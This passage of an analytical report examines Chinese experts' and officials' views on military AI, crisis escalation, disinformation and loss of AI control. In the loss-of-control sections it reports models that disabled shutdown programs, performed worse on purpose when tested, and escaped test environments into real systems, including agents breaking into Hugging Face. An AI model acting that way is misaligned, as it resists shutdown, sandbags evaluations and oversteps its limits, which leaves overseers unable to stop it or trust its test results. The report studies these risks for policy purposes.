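That division is hard to maintain because leaders rely on intelligence to judge whether an attack is under way. Keeping AI out of the launch decision alone would leave most of the problem unsolved. Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research group, told the *New York Times* that nobody is handing launch decisions to AI, but that AI will shape all the information leaders use to decide whether to launch, according to La Nouvelle Tribune. Qi makes much the same point when he describes AI as "embedded" throughout the system.

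Sun partly recognizes this, warning that in many systems with a human nominally in charge, the person's role shrinks to formal approval, with little real chance to intervene. Two researchers at China's Academy of Military Sciences suggested that AI and other technologies could cut the American nuclear decision process from the usual 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. This is a hypothetical scenario about a rival, so it is poor evidence of American plans. But it shows how severe the problem could become, because a president with 90 seconds could comply with the 2024 leaders' statement on human control of nuclear weapons and still do little more than approve a computer's conclusion.

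### When a malfunction looks like an attack

In Xiao and colleagues' collection, Xiao warns that governments may mistake AI failures for "hostile intent", which could start a crisis nobody intended. When a system acts largely by itself and nobody can see how it reached a decision, outsiders will struggle to tell whether it malfunctioned, escalated by accident or carried out an ordered attack.

Sisson's model of a crisis helps to explain why. She divides it into four phases:

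- **Initiation:** something goes wrong, or a government decides to act.
- **Action:** a military system does something as a result.
- **Effect:** people die or equipment stops working.
- **Response:** the damaged country repairs, confronts or retaliates.

The damaged country sees the action and its effects but not the cause, which lies in the first phase, inside somebody else's software or chain of command. The same dead radar screen could result from an ordinary bug, an error that even the operators can't explain, a signal distorted by natural interference, or an attack, whether authorised or not.

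In September 2026 Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University, who takes part in the same US-China dialogue, described how automation could worsen a crisis. As BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation* summarises it, a defensive AI system responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country mistakes the response for an intentional attack and retaliates before officials have worked out what happened. Governments might have only minutes, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

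How a government interprets an accident depends heavily on what it suspected beforehand. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief in the light of new evidence, makes this precise. All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose that a warning network goes down, and that such an outage is 80 percent likely if the rival is attacking and 5 percent likely if it is not. The updated probability of an attack is then:

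(prior × 0.80) ÷ [(prior × 0.80) + ((1 − prior) × 0.05)]

The "prior" is the probability that the government gave to an attack before the outage. If it was 2 percent, the probability of an attack given the outage is 0.016 ÷ 0.065, or about 25 percent. If it was 20 percent, the result is 0.16 ÷ 0.20, or 80 percent. Two governments can therefore reason correctly from the same outage, yet one concludes that an accident is more likely and the other that it is probably under attack.

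Xiao doesn't say so, but the claim also depends on how often the network fails by itself, which the example puts at 5 percent. If AI made the network less reliable and that figure rose to 20 percent, the more suspicious government should put the chance of an attack at 50 percent instead of 80, because frequent failures make each failure weaker evidence of an attack. Xiao's claim is therefore strongest for new systems, whose real failure rate nobody knows and whose operators may rely on an outdated figure.

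Sun suggests that militaries log AI errors in detail and record each time a system's decision differs sharply from what its operators expected. He doesn't put it in these terms, but a country could use these records to learn the failure rate of its own networks without telling a rival anything.

A lower probability might not prevent a war. A leader who thinks the country's missiles won't survive a first strike may act on a 25 percent chance of attack, because waiting could mean losing them. An accident of the kind Xiao describes is therefore much more dangerous if Qi is right about detection.

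A phone call could lower suspicion, but only if it comes with evidence that an attacker would find hard to fake, since an attacker and an innocent government would both say it was an accident. Sun therefore wants crisis channels to include technical means of telling failures from hostile acts, and Qi has drafted a short template of facts to exchange during an incident. BOL News reports that experts doubt the existing US-China military channel can cope with a fast-moving crisis.

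Xiao cites no past accident that one government mistook for an AI attack. The closest recent parallel involved two companies in the same country. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. If they had entered a Chinese ministry's network instead, officials in Beijing would have had to decide whether to believe that no American had ordered the intrusion.

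### Dong Ting on disinformation

A convincing AI-generated fake can also start a crisis. In an essay in Xiao and colleagues' collection, Dong Ting asks whether the two countries could handle AI disinformation together instead of accusing each other of it.

Dong writes that AI "collapses the time between suspicion and conviction". An unverified video can spread everywhere within a few hours. By the time anyone has established the facts, diplomats have protested, the public is angry and platforms have acted. Journalists have long had to choose between waiting to check a story and risking publishing something false, and Dong thinks governments now face the same choice. Distrust increases the danger, because people assume the worst about anything unclear and may decide within hours that a foreign government organised the video.

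Someone can make a realistic fake video in minutes, while professional forensic checks take days or weeks. Dong says that a leader can hardly tell an angry public to wait. She doesn't expect better media education to solve this, because the problem doesn't start with the public.

Dong finds a model in the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, messages between the two capitals routinely took several hours, and an important one from Khrushchev to Kennedy took nearly twelve to receive and decode. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link. Dong says they first used it formally during the 1967 Six-Day War, and again in the Indo-Pakistani War of 1971 and the Yom Kippur War of 1973. The link settled none of their basic disputes, but she credits it with giving leaders a few hours of breathing room more than once.

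Dong also warns of a slower danger, that future influence campaigns may target AI models instead of people. Many people now ask chatbots about Taiwan or trade disputes, and poor material online today could shape the answers models give in a few years. She doubts that deleting and labelling fakes can keep up, so she wants governments to put authoritative records online in forms that both fact checkers and machines can read.

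She ends with three proposals:

- **Time to check:** Within existing crisis channels, the two governments would add an arrangement for AI-generated content in major incidents, giving them a few hours to consult and verify before either responds politically.
- **Labels that cross borders:** Each country's technical standards for recording where an image or video came from would work with the other's. Either side could then trace a video and see whether someone had altered it.
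- **Better sources:** Each country would publish more authoritative material, so that AI models have credible primary sources on US-China issues.

The consultation period is the most promising idea, though the hotline comparison supports it only in part. The hotline was a response to genuine messages arriving too slowly in 1962, but a faster line does not authenticate fake videos, which arrive quickly. A few hours is also much less than the days or weeks that Dong says forensic work takes. In that time, the other government could still say where its ships or aircraft were and provide some evidence. The channel would also need protection. Colin Kahl, replying to Sisson, proposes that each side promise never to fake official communications with AI and that both agree on ways to verify text and voice.

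Shared labels would help verify genuine footage but would do less against forgers, who can choose tools that add no label. The proposal about sources leaves open who decides which ones are authoritative. A government that censors its own media would be supplying material for foreign chatbots, and American readers may see that as the influence campaign Dong warns about.

Dong says neither government has reason to want a world in which nobody has time to correct mistakes. That is probably true in a military crisis, but in calmer periods each may still gain from false stories that damage the other, which could be why the subject has barely come up in the dialogues. She names no US-China crisis started by an AI fake, so the risk she describes is easy to imagine but unproven.

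### The official Chinese line

Chinese officials share much of the scholars' vocabulary. *Proposal made to limit military use of AI tech* (Zhao, 2021) reports that China submitted its first position paper on military AI to a UN conference on conventional weapons in December 2021. The *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2021) asks countries, especially major ones, to develop military AI prudently and not to seek "absolute military advantage". It says people must control "relevant weapon systems" and be able to suspend them at any time. It also asks countries to regulate systems according to risk and not to use immature technology that could have serious consequences.

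*Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), a later submission to the UN by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, repeats most of this and also calls for testing based on levels of risk. The white paper of November 2025 gives the subject more prominence. Jamestown Foundation points out that it has a whole chapter on emerging fields such as outer space, cyberspace and AI, unlike China's arms control papers of 1995 and 2005. The white paper says that people must bear final responsibility for military AI and that China will not join an AI arms race, but also that China is advancing its own "military intelligence".

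These papers support the scholars on general principles but leave out most of the difficult details. None explains which weapon systems are "relevant" or what a person must be able to do for control to be real. The 2021 paper never mentions nuclear weapons. The white paper has a long section on nuclear policy, but its short section on military AI doesn't discuss nuclear command. Sun's warning about people who merely approve a machine's choice goes further than any of these papers.

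Officials also blame the United States far more than the scholars do. Qi describes two countries caught in the same spiral, but the white paper says that "a certain country" seeks absolute strategic superiority. In March 2026, defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin responded to reports that the Pentagon wanted unrestricted access to American companies' AI. TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits* quotes him warning that the world of *The Terminator* "could one day come true". Defence Minister Dong Jun was more conciliatory at a Beijing forum that September. He urged countries to share experience and strengthen risk assessment, according to Business Standard's *China Defence Minister Dong Jun urges nations to step up AI oversight*.

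China has been cautious about signing other countries' texts on military AI. The main international meetings on the subject are the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits. According to RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, more than 50 countries endorsed the document from the 2023 summit in The Hague, and more than 60 endorsed the one from Seoul in 2024. Only 40 had endorsed the third document, from A Coruña in Spain, by late February 2026, and it was the first that neither China nor the United States supported.

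*US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reports that tension between the United States and its European allies made some countries hesitate. That tension hardly explains why China opted out. In its papers, Beijing consistently prefers rules made at the UN, and it says in the white paper that rules written by blocs of countries cannot replace universally accepted ones. The objection could be sincere, but it also lets China support strict principles in its own papers without making a commitment that other countries might hold it to.

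Retired officers could help fill in what the official papers omit. Sun says they and scholars should discuss risk assessment and crisis decision-making in unofficial talks. Unlike most professors of international relations, former officers such as Zhou Bo know from experience how an army passes on orders and doubtful reports. However, their knowledge of current AI systems will soon be out of date.

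### Western objections about secrecy and verification

Many Western analysts think that China's secrecy causes part of the instability its scholars describe. Liang notes that the 2025 white paper neither acknowledges nor explains the growth of China's nuclear forces. The Pentagon's annual report, published a month later, said that China had placed missiles in about 100 silos at new bases and had launched several long-range missiles in quick succession in a December 2024 test. It put China's warhead count in the low 600s and said that the count could reach 1,000 by 2030 and that Beijing had "no appetite" for arms control talks.

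The white paper says that openness about intentions matters most. It calls China's no-first-use policy the most practical form of transparency and says that the countries with the largest arsenals should cut theirs first. It also mentions that China gave other countries advance notice of a missile test in September 2024. The American analyst Rust thinks that fuller disclosure was never likely (*How Should We Read China’s First White Paper on Arms Control*, 2025).

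Qi's nuclear argument suggests a better defence of China's secrecy than the official one. If AI helps an attacker to find missiles, a country with few of them has good reason to hide where they are. But this justifies only some of the secrecy, because China could state how many warheads it has, or whether it would launch on warning, without revealing where its missiles are. Its silence on these points also raises American suspicion before a crisis begins, and the outage example shows how much damage suspicion can do.

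The complaint about talks is now slightly out of date. Clubic reports that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks at Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. It is too early to know whether China will disclose more in that dialogue than it has in its white papers.

Verification is a harder problem, and it isn't specific to China. Kahl, in his reply to Sisson, explains that the same AI software may sit on military and civilian networks, and that a drone with AI looks much like one without it. To tell them apart reliably, inspectors would have to look inside the systems, which could expose weaknesses or help spies. Sun agrees that verification is difficult and that the two countries are unlikely to become open about nuclear weapons soon.

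The replies from both sides propose more modest measures. Kahl suggests steps that would be useful even without inspections, such as notifying each other of exercises with AI-enabled weapons and exchanging documents on how each military tests its systems. Qi would accept limited sharing of testing practices. The Straits Times reports that Jiang wants a common definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries can't use the same words for very different levels of automation. Each government could still cheat on such measures, but an unannounced exercise would be visible, unlike a change to the software inside a missile.

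## Do they believe AI could escape human control?

Loss of control is the fear that people could no longer switch an AI system off. It differs from the fear of a military accident, which can start a war even if the operators could have switched the system off. Most of the Chinese authors who write in English accept that AI could escape human control, and so does the Chinese government. They say much less about when this could happen, and hardly any of them want AI companies to slow down.

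When a Chinese official worries in public about losing control of AI, American readers learn little about whether Beijing would agree to a pause. Writers on this subject often conflate the claims that loss of control is possible, that it is near, and that it justifies slowing AI development. An official could believe it is possible without believing it is near, and could believe both and still think a slowdown is the wrong response.

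### Fu Ying and Xiao Qian

Fu Ying made her best-known remark on the subject at a side event of the Paris AI summit on 10 February 2025, where she shared a stage with Yoshua Bengio. CGTN's *Fu Ying says international cooperation only viable way to keep AI power*, based on a report by the state news agency Xinhua, gives the agency's paraphrase that AI could "beat humankind" if countries confront it on their own. *As long as U.S. and China can cooperate and work together* (Fu, 2025), a summary of her remarks, is milder: if countries stay at odds and even use advanced AI against each other, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand".

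Fu first gave this answer in 2019, to the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger, at a discussion in Beijing. She was still giving almost the same answer six years later, after enormous advances in AI, which suggests that it is mainly a view about politics. She doesn't explain how rivalry would make AI more likely to escape human control. Perhaps each side would give its systems more freedom and less testing, and neither would warn the other about failures. Cooperation would help with those problems, but two friendly governments could still build AI that nobody knows how to control.

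It is also unclear whether Fu had very advanced AI in mind. In the summary of her remarks, she says China pays close attention to discussions of "AGI risks". In an article from later that month, *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, Fu (2025) refers instead to the risks of "generative AI", a term that covers ordinary chatbots. An editor may have expanded the abbreviation wrongly, but the two versions describe different worries.

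Xiao Qian has used the word "existential" at least twice. In an April 2025 essay, she wanted the two countries to rebuild trust and "address the existential risks of AI". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, quotes the essay in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Because that document collects encouraging statements, it is useful for finding them but a poor guide to how common they are. In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (2026), Xiao wrote that the two countries must not become "joint contributors to systemic—or even existential—risk".

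Xiao never describes how AI would threaten human existence. The only example of loss of control in her March 2026 essay concerns military AI, and her remedies are modest. She wants the two countries to exchange information about AI failures, agree on basic safety principles for high-risk uses and keep channels open for crises. In September 2026, according to the text CISS posted, she added that laboratory leaders in both countries now talk openly about preparing for AGI, and named Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Z.ai. She treats this as a reason for the two governments to talk, and doesn't ask the laboratories to stop.

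### A very broad definition

CISS, the strategists' own institution, has tried to define loss of control. Li Qiang, a specialist in military law, wrote its *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), and Xiao edited it. Li found no established definition in Chinese writing on AI, so he wrote one. Under his definition, loss of control occurs when an AI system "fails to operate in accordance with human-intended objectives", or when people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene.

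The definition is very broad because meeting either half is enough. A chatbot that invents a court case has failed to do what its makers intended, so it arguably meets the first half, even though the user can still close the chat. On this reading, loss of control happens every day, but only the second half describes AI that has escaped human control.

The glossary also includes "loss of control" over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, a phrase from Chinese government guidance. It refers to the danger that terrorists might learn from AI how to make such weapons, which Americans would call misuse. An American and a Chinese delegate could agree to work on "loss of control" and discover later that the American meant rogue AI while the Chinese delegate meant terrorists using AI.

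Li suggests that two tests international law applies to armed groups could also settle who is responsible for an AI system's actions. A state has "overall control" of an armed group if it supports the group and helps to organise or plan its military actions. "Effective control" is stricter and requires proof that the state ordered the particular act. The two tests could give different results for the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had set up the evaluation and supplied the computers, so it arguably had overall control, but it had not ordered the break-in. A government in the same position could truthfully deny ordering an attack and still be responsible for it under the "overall control" test.

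### Zeng Yi and the superintelligence article

The bluntest warnings come from Zeng Yi, a scientist. He told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI could cause human extinction in both the short and the long term, and that nobody had given superintelligence a practical reason to protect people. In a March 2024 interview quoted by MIRI, he said that a superintelligence might see humans the way humans see ants. In April 2026, he told a panel with US Senator Bernie Sanders that there was no scientific evidence of a practical way to make superintelligence safe enough. By September, in a paper shared with CBS News for *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, he was writing that the danger of extinction was "growing by the day".

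Zeng also gave an interview to Peng Fei, a commentator at *People's Daily*. *China Daily* published excerpts on 12 February 2026 under the headline *Superintelligence development: Better slow than sorry*. *China Daily*'s editors noted that the views were not necessarily the newspaper's.

Zeng considers ordinary problems such as privacy leaks and disinformation manageable, because developers can attack their own models, fix the weaknesses and test again. He argues that superintelligence would be different, because it would surpass people in every respect and they couldn't understand much of its thinking. Even a small difference between its goals and human values could then end in catastrophe. Developers now teach models human preferences mainly by having people rate their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Zeng expects this to fail with superintelligence.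 He doesn't explain why, but people would struggle to rate answers they don't understand.

His remedy is less convincing than his diagnosis. He hopes that AI will develop empathy and altruism on its own instead of only following rules imposed from outside, but he doesn't say how to bring this about or check that it had worked. He also assumes that a superintelligence would be conscious, but the danger doesn't depend on that, since a system without consciousness could still pursue a harmful goal competently.

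Zeng says that without a proven method, it is "better to slow down a bit" than to risk an irreversible disaster. He had already signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. The article shows that journalists at two Party newspapers were willing to give space to this argument, but not that the Party agrees with it. *China Daily* itself attacked American calls for a slowdown seven months later.

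### Three versions of an official scenario

The government's fullest account of loss of control is in the AI Safety Governance Framework, a guide to AI risks and remedies. The National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which writes technical standards, has issued a new version every September since 2024.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists AI escaping human control last among its risks, under "ethical risks", after discrimination and changes to employment and education. In a single sentence, it says that future AI might acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to seize control from people.

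The 2025 version, which the CISS glossary quotes, adds that this scenario may begin with "sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence" that allow AI to gather resources, replicate itself and become self-aware. AI might then seek power and compete with people for control. The Chinese text is slightly more cautious than the official English, saying only that such a leap can't be ruled out.

If AI improves gradually, testers have a chance to notice each dangerous ability while it is still weak. But after a sudden leap in ability, they might learn little about this month's model from last month's results.

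The 2025 document also made preventing loss of control one of its governing principles and referred to risks that could threaten humanity's survival. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory quoted by Xu, called the new emphasis on human control of technology a "major leap" in the logic of governance.

Much of the change in 2026 concerns what AI already does. The foreword to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that AI has begun to show recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps make better AI. It says the world should watch whether its speed and direction will exceed what people can foresee and control. The framework still lists escape from human control among AI's possible wider effects on society, but it also lists "behaviour that departs from expectations", alongside hallucinations, among the present flaws of AI models.

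A separate box describes three kinds of incident, which the drafters attribute to industry reports:

- Some models refused to stop when users told them to shut down, and changed or disabled the shutdown program so that they could keep working.
- Some models noticed that they were being tested, then performed worse on purpose or hid what they had done.
- Some models broke out of a test environment to get a better score and entered real systems outside it.

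The last description fits the Hugging Face break-in. None of these incidents amounts to AI that nobody can stop, because a tester can still cut the power. But they give some support to parts of the 2024 scenario, such as AI taking resources without permission, and none showed any sign of self-awareness. The 2024 scenario mentioned self-awareness in the same sentence as seizing control, which made the whole scenario sound further away than it needed to.

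### Who wrote it, and whom it binds

Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), a Carnegie Endowment study, traces the second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's most powerful internet and AI regulator. The CAC guided the project, and two bodies under it, TC260 and China's national computer emergency response centre, released the text. Experts from government-linked institutes, universities and companies including Alibaba and Huawei contributed. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for the third version.

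The framework is not binding. Sheehan and Singer compare it to the voluntary AI risk guide of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but they expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster. TC260 published a draft plan for the necessary standards four months after the first version, and some of them, on labelling AI-generated content, had taken effect by October 2025. Ten days after the second version, the committee invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading AI risks. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), says regulators may use the third version as a benchmark although it isn't mandatory.

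Loss of control could still be the last risk these standards address. Sheehan and Singer count nearly 30 risks in the framework's second version and note that control of politically sensitive content has driven most of China's binding AI rules. A company can meet one requirement that came out of the framework by labeling its videos correctly, which does nothing to prevent runaway AI.

Three Chinese agencies issued a policy on AI agents in May 2026 that names "operational loss of control" as a risk, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report published by CNA. Under the policy, developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users must keep the final say over decisions. China has also begun to draft a mandatory safety standard for agents. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told Reuters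 it would be the first of its kind in the world.

### Xi's speech and the word "controllable"

At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping called for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response to ensure that AI is "always under human control", according to *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. He also wanted countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", in a passage that MIRI quotes.

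Rebecca Arcesati, an analyst at the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin, calls this Xi's first known mention of losing control of AI specifically. CBS News dates an explicit warning to June, so he may have first mentioned it a few weeks earlier. In January he had raised the danger of losing control at a Politburo study session, but he was talking about future technologies in general. Arcesati writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that she doubts Chinese leaders are worried about alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals match human intentions. She thinks Xi's reference to "inherent" risks might hint at such a worry.

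Chinese AI policy has used the word "controllable" (*kekong*, 可控) since at least the government's 2017 AI plan. Arcesati notes that it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology over foreign products. Sheehan and Singer make the political meaning explicit when they write that AI that escaped human control would also escape the Party's control.

In Xi's speech and the framework, "controllable" in its safety sense describes something the state can bring about through good management, whereas a Western researcher might treat it as a property that a given model could lack. Officials describe control as a sequence of tasks. Developers test a model before release and keep testing it as it changes. Companies assess themselves, outside bodies check their work and regulators carry out spot checks, according to CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Operators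 should be able to find and deal with any fault. For extreme situations, the 2025 framework suggests "circuit breakers" and "one-click control", with people keeping the final decision at critical stages.

This is sensible for most AI failures, and Chinese officials acknowledge that the system is incomplete. Wang Zhiwei, who works at a technical centre of the CAC, told state television that the lack of regular professional testing of safety guardrails was an urgent gap.

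The incidents in TC260's own box raise a more basic difficulty. TC260 concedes that the new behaviour challenges both the validity of testing and the ability to interrupt a model. A regulator who relies on tests needs models that perform honestly in them, and an emergency stop has to work even when the model would do better on its task without it. More inspectors and better monitoring may be enough for today's systems, but they would not solve Zeng's problem of a system that its overseers can't understand.

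Open-weight models are even harder to reconcile with constant human control, because a circuit breaker can't stop copies that people have already downloaded. TC260 acknowledges in the 2026 framework that users can remove an open model's safety mechanisms and that developers can't repair every copy. Xi still encouraged open source in the same speech, and Fu defended it in Paris because outsiders can find the flaws. She is right about that advantage, but finding a flaw doesn't fix the copies already in use. CNA reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 got round a British government test environment in August 2026.

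### Whether they think it is near

Few Chinese authors say when AI might escape human control. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, came closest to an official estimate in November 2025, when it ranked AI risks by severity, likelihood and how mature the technology is. AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, reports that CAICT gave self-awareness and loss of control "medium-low priority". CAICT judged that the harm would be very severe but was unlikely in the near future.

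That judgement now looks less secure. CAICT itself added tests for deception and loss of control to its safety benchmark in February 2026, as AI Safety in China reported. In May, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2026) reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. The break-ins followed in the summer, and in September TC260 stated that self-improvement had begun. These bodies differ in their methods and ministries, so their findings don't form a neat trend, but none of the later evidence makes the danger look more distant.

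Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group offers a less flattering explanation in the DigiChina forum. She says that Chinese decision makers treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern while China's models lagged behind American ones. As the models approached the frontier, officials gained a reason to join the international discussion. Lu leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic. It could be neither, because a country with weak models has less to fear from losing control of them.

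### Possible, but no reason to slow down?

Opinions divide most clearly on slowing down:

| Author or body | Is loss of control possible? | Is it near? | Is it a reason to slow down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng Yi | Yes, and it could cause extinction | Danger growing, no date | Yes |
| Fu Ying | Yes, if countries stay at odds | No date | Doesn't propose it |
| Xiao Qian | Yes, as a possible "existential" risk | No date | Doesn't propose it |
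| CAICT | Yes | Unlikely soon | Wants monitoring and preparation |
| Chinese government | Yes | Sees early signs | No |

The government's answer is clear from its conduct as well as its statements. Since early 2026, it has pushed to bring AI into every industry. CNA points out that Beijing can hold products back, as in 2023, when Chinese companies delayed chatbot launches for months while the CAC finished its rules. But companies could keep building better models during that delay. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI told CBS News that a coordinated slowdown "might not be the right frame" for approaching the Chinese government or Chinese companies.

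It is consistent to accept the danger and reject a slowdown. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI able to resist its operators is four years away and reliable controls are six years away. Delaying the AI by two years would close the gap, but so would finishing the controls two years early, which is in effect what Beijing proposes. A slowdown could achieve nothing if it delayed the controls by just as long, for instance because researchers need to study the newest models.

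The position becomes harder to defend if the timing is uncertain. After the kind of leap that TC260 described in 2025, the four years might shrink to one, and no amount of extra effort would finish the controls in time. TC260 therefore has a better reason to consider slowing down than CAICT, which thought the danger remote. Fu and Xiao have a reason too. The Singapore lecturer Alex Capri, quoted by CBS News, describes the two countries as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would be safer with restraint but each speeds up for fear of the other. That is an argument against slowing down alone. Fu believes that rivalry gives machines the upper hand, which would seem to support a joint slowdown, yet neither she nor Xiao discusses one. They may suspect that any pause would preserve the American lead.

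Some Chinese experts have proposed letting development continue while giving someone the authority to stop it. A World Internet Conference report that Zeng co-led in November 2025 suggested international emergency procedures for suspending risky experiments and halting the deployment of models. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants a "safety valve" in Chinese law that would let the State Council, China's cabinet, temporarily suspend the development of specific high-risk AI. This approach fits the official view of the danger better than flatly refusing to slow down, because nobody has to know in advance when to stop. Someone must still recognise when that time has come, and Zhou wants strict criteria so that officials can't abuse the power. He meant the valve to follow a comprehensive AI law, and he acknowledged that Chinese legal scholars had not agreed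 that the country needed one.

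## Why do they count American policy among the dangers?

Fu Ying divides concerns about AI safety into three levels: everyday applications, the risks of future AI, and "geopolitical interference." She added the third in her February 2025 article on the Paris summit, referring to years of American efforts to block China's technological progress. Several of her colleagues make similar claims. They usually present American policy as an obstacle to managing other dangers together, but sometimes they call it a danger in itself because it leaves China without tools that Americans have.

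### How a race could cause accidents

Xiao's *Beyond the AI Race* gives the most detailed version of the obstacle argument. Xiao argues that when people describe AI as a race, every gain for one country looks like a loss for the other, and officials come to see even precautions as hostile moves. Speed becomes the priority. Companies and governments disclose less, and sharing information about risks becomes politically awkward, so the two countries duplicate each other's work and leave blind spots. When a system fails, a suspicious rival is more likely to mistake the failure for an attack. Xiao adds that politicians can hardly propose cooperation without seeming to concede an advantage.

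American politics offers some evidence for that last point. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that allies of the US tech industry criticised Senator Bernie Sanders for holding a panel on AI's "existential threat" with two Chinese scholars, apparently the event at which Zeng Yi spoke. American companies have also helped spread talk of an AI race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page advertisement that Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, placed in *The Washington Post* the day after attending Trump's 2025 inauguration. Its message to the new president was "America Must Win the AI War."

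Such language can change what a government has reason to do. Suppose, using invented figures, that rushing raises a country's chance of winning by 30 percentage points and the chance of a disaster by 10. Rushing then pays as long as:

0.30 × value of winning > 0.10 × cost of disaster

A government would hold back only if the disaster were more than three times as bad as victory was good. A leader who says that victory decides everything is placing a higher value on winning, so it takes a much worse disaster to justify caution.

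The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a fuller model from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. The outcome depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much the winner gains, how much harm losing control would do and how sure the countries are that the prize exists. Depending on these values, both countries pause, both race, both want to pause but fear being cheated, or the leader pauses while the other sprints to overtake it.

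Xiao's argument has two gaps. First, companies would probably hurry even if their governments were on good terms. According to ChinaTalk, Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote on his blog in September 2026 that slacking off would achieve nothing because other companies' models would develop anyway. Second, mistrust has slowed safety talks but not stopped them. The two presidents made their statement on nuclear weapons in November 2024, while American chip controls were in force, and the dialogue between CISS and Brookings has continued throughout.

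### Export controls and "overstretched" security

In her reply to Sisson, Xiao writes that Washington has "broadened its definition of national security". She lists tighter screening of foreign investment, export controls on critical technologies and the addition of Chinese firms to the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply. Chinese officials often call this "overstretching" national security. They mean that a government can call almost any commercial advantage a security matter and then refuse to discuss it.

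Some Americans agree, including Samm Sacks, a scholar of US-China technology policy, who told Capelouto that when everything becomes a China security issue, nothing does. But Beijing's own concept of security is at least as broad, so it is in a poor position to complain. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published a major article on AI in September 2026. In ChinaTalk's reading, Chen puts the regime's political security before everything else and views threats to the economy and society in those terms.

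Xiao's remedy is more even-handed than the slogan. She wants both countries to define the sensitive areas where they can't cooperate and then stop expanding them, so she accepts that some restrictions are legitimate. But advanced chips would be hard to classify, since the same chip can be used to train a translation program or a system that picks military targets.

The link between export controls and resentment is clearer than the link between export controls and accidents. Xiao says that a fragmented technological world increases the risk of losing control over the technology, but she doesn't explain how. Chinese laboratories that are short of chips might skimp on safety tests, which also use computing power, but the shortage also delays the models that would need testing. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research centre GovAI, thinks that advanced chips and memory are still the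 main limit on China's computing power. If she is right, the controls cause both a real delay and mistrust, and whether that makes anyone safer depends on what American companies do with the extra time.

### Monopoly and unequal access

Chen's article goes further than Xiao's essays. In the passage ChinaTalk translates, he accuses "certain countries" of exploiting their head start in AI theory, model design and computing power to keep the newest technology from others. His examples include entity lists, monopolies over industry standards and closed-source models. CNA reports that he also warned that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure.

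Chinese defenders can't use Mythos to check their own systems, so Chen is warning of a security risk in the ordinary sense, one that a security minister would be negligent to ignore. The complaint about industry standards is different, because exclusion from a market or a standards body reduces a country's income and influence without exposing its power grid to attack.

The two complaints may soon be harder to separate. People's Daily Online's *Washington's AI split strategy is already dead on arrival* (2026), a commentary from the state-run newspaper *Global Times*, responds to a Reuters report that Washington is preparing to make dozens of countries choose between Beijing's framework and an American-led AI alliance. If alliance members also shared warnings about AI failures only with each other, countries outside the alliance would be less safe as well as poorer.

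The Hugging Face break-in is the best evidence that restricted access can harm defenders. CNA reports that Hugging Face analysed the intrusion with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China's Z.ai, because more tightly restricted American models were less useful for the forensic work. But a model that helps defenders find flaws will usually help attackers find them too, so equal access isn't obviously safer than unequal.

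Liu, the DeepSeek researcher, has a different fear, that a few companies will keep the best AI and leave everyone else with feeble versions. He wants the most advanced AI to be open and cheap, and he compared Anthropic permanently controlling it to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. The comparison is grotesque, but ChinaTalk reports that comments on the post from Chinese readers were overwhelmingly supportive, which suggests that the resentment extends well beyond officials. Liu's worry about concentrated power would apply equally to a Chinese company or the Chinese government.

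### Dong Ting on who defines the risk

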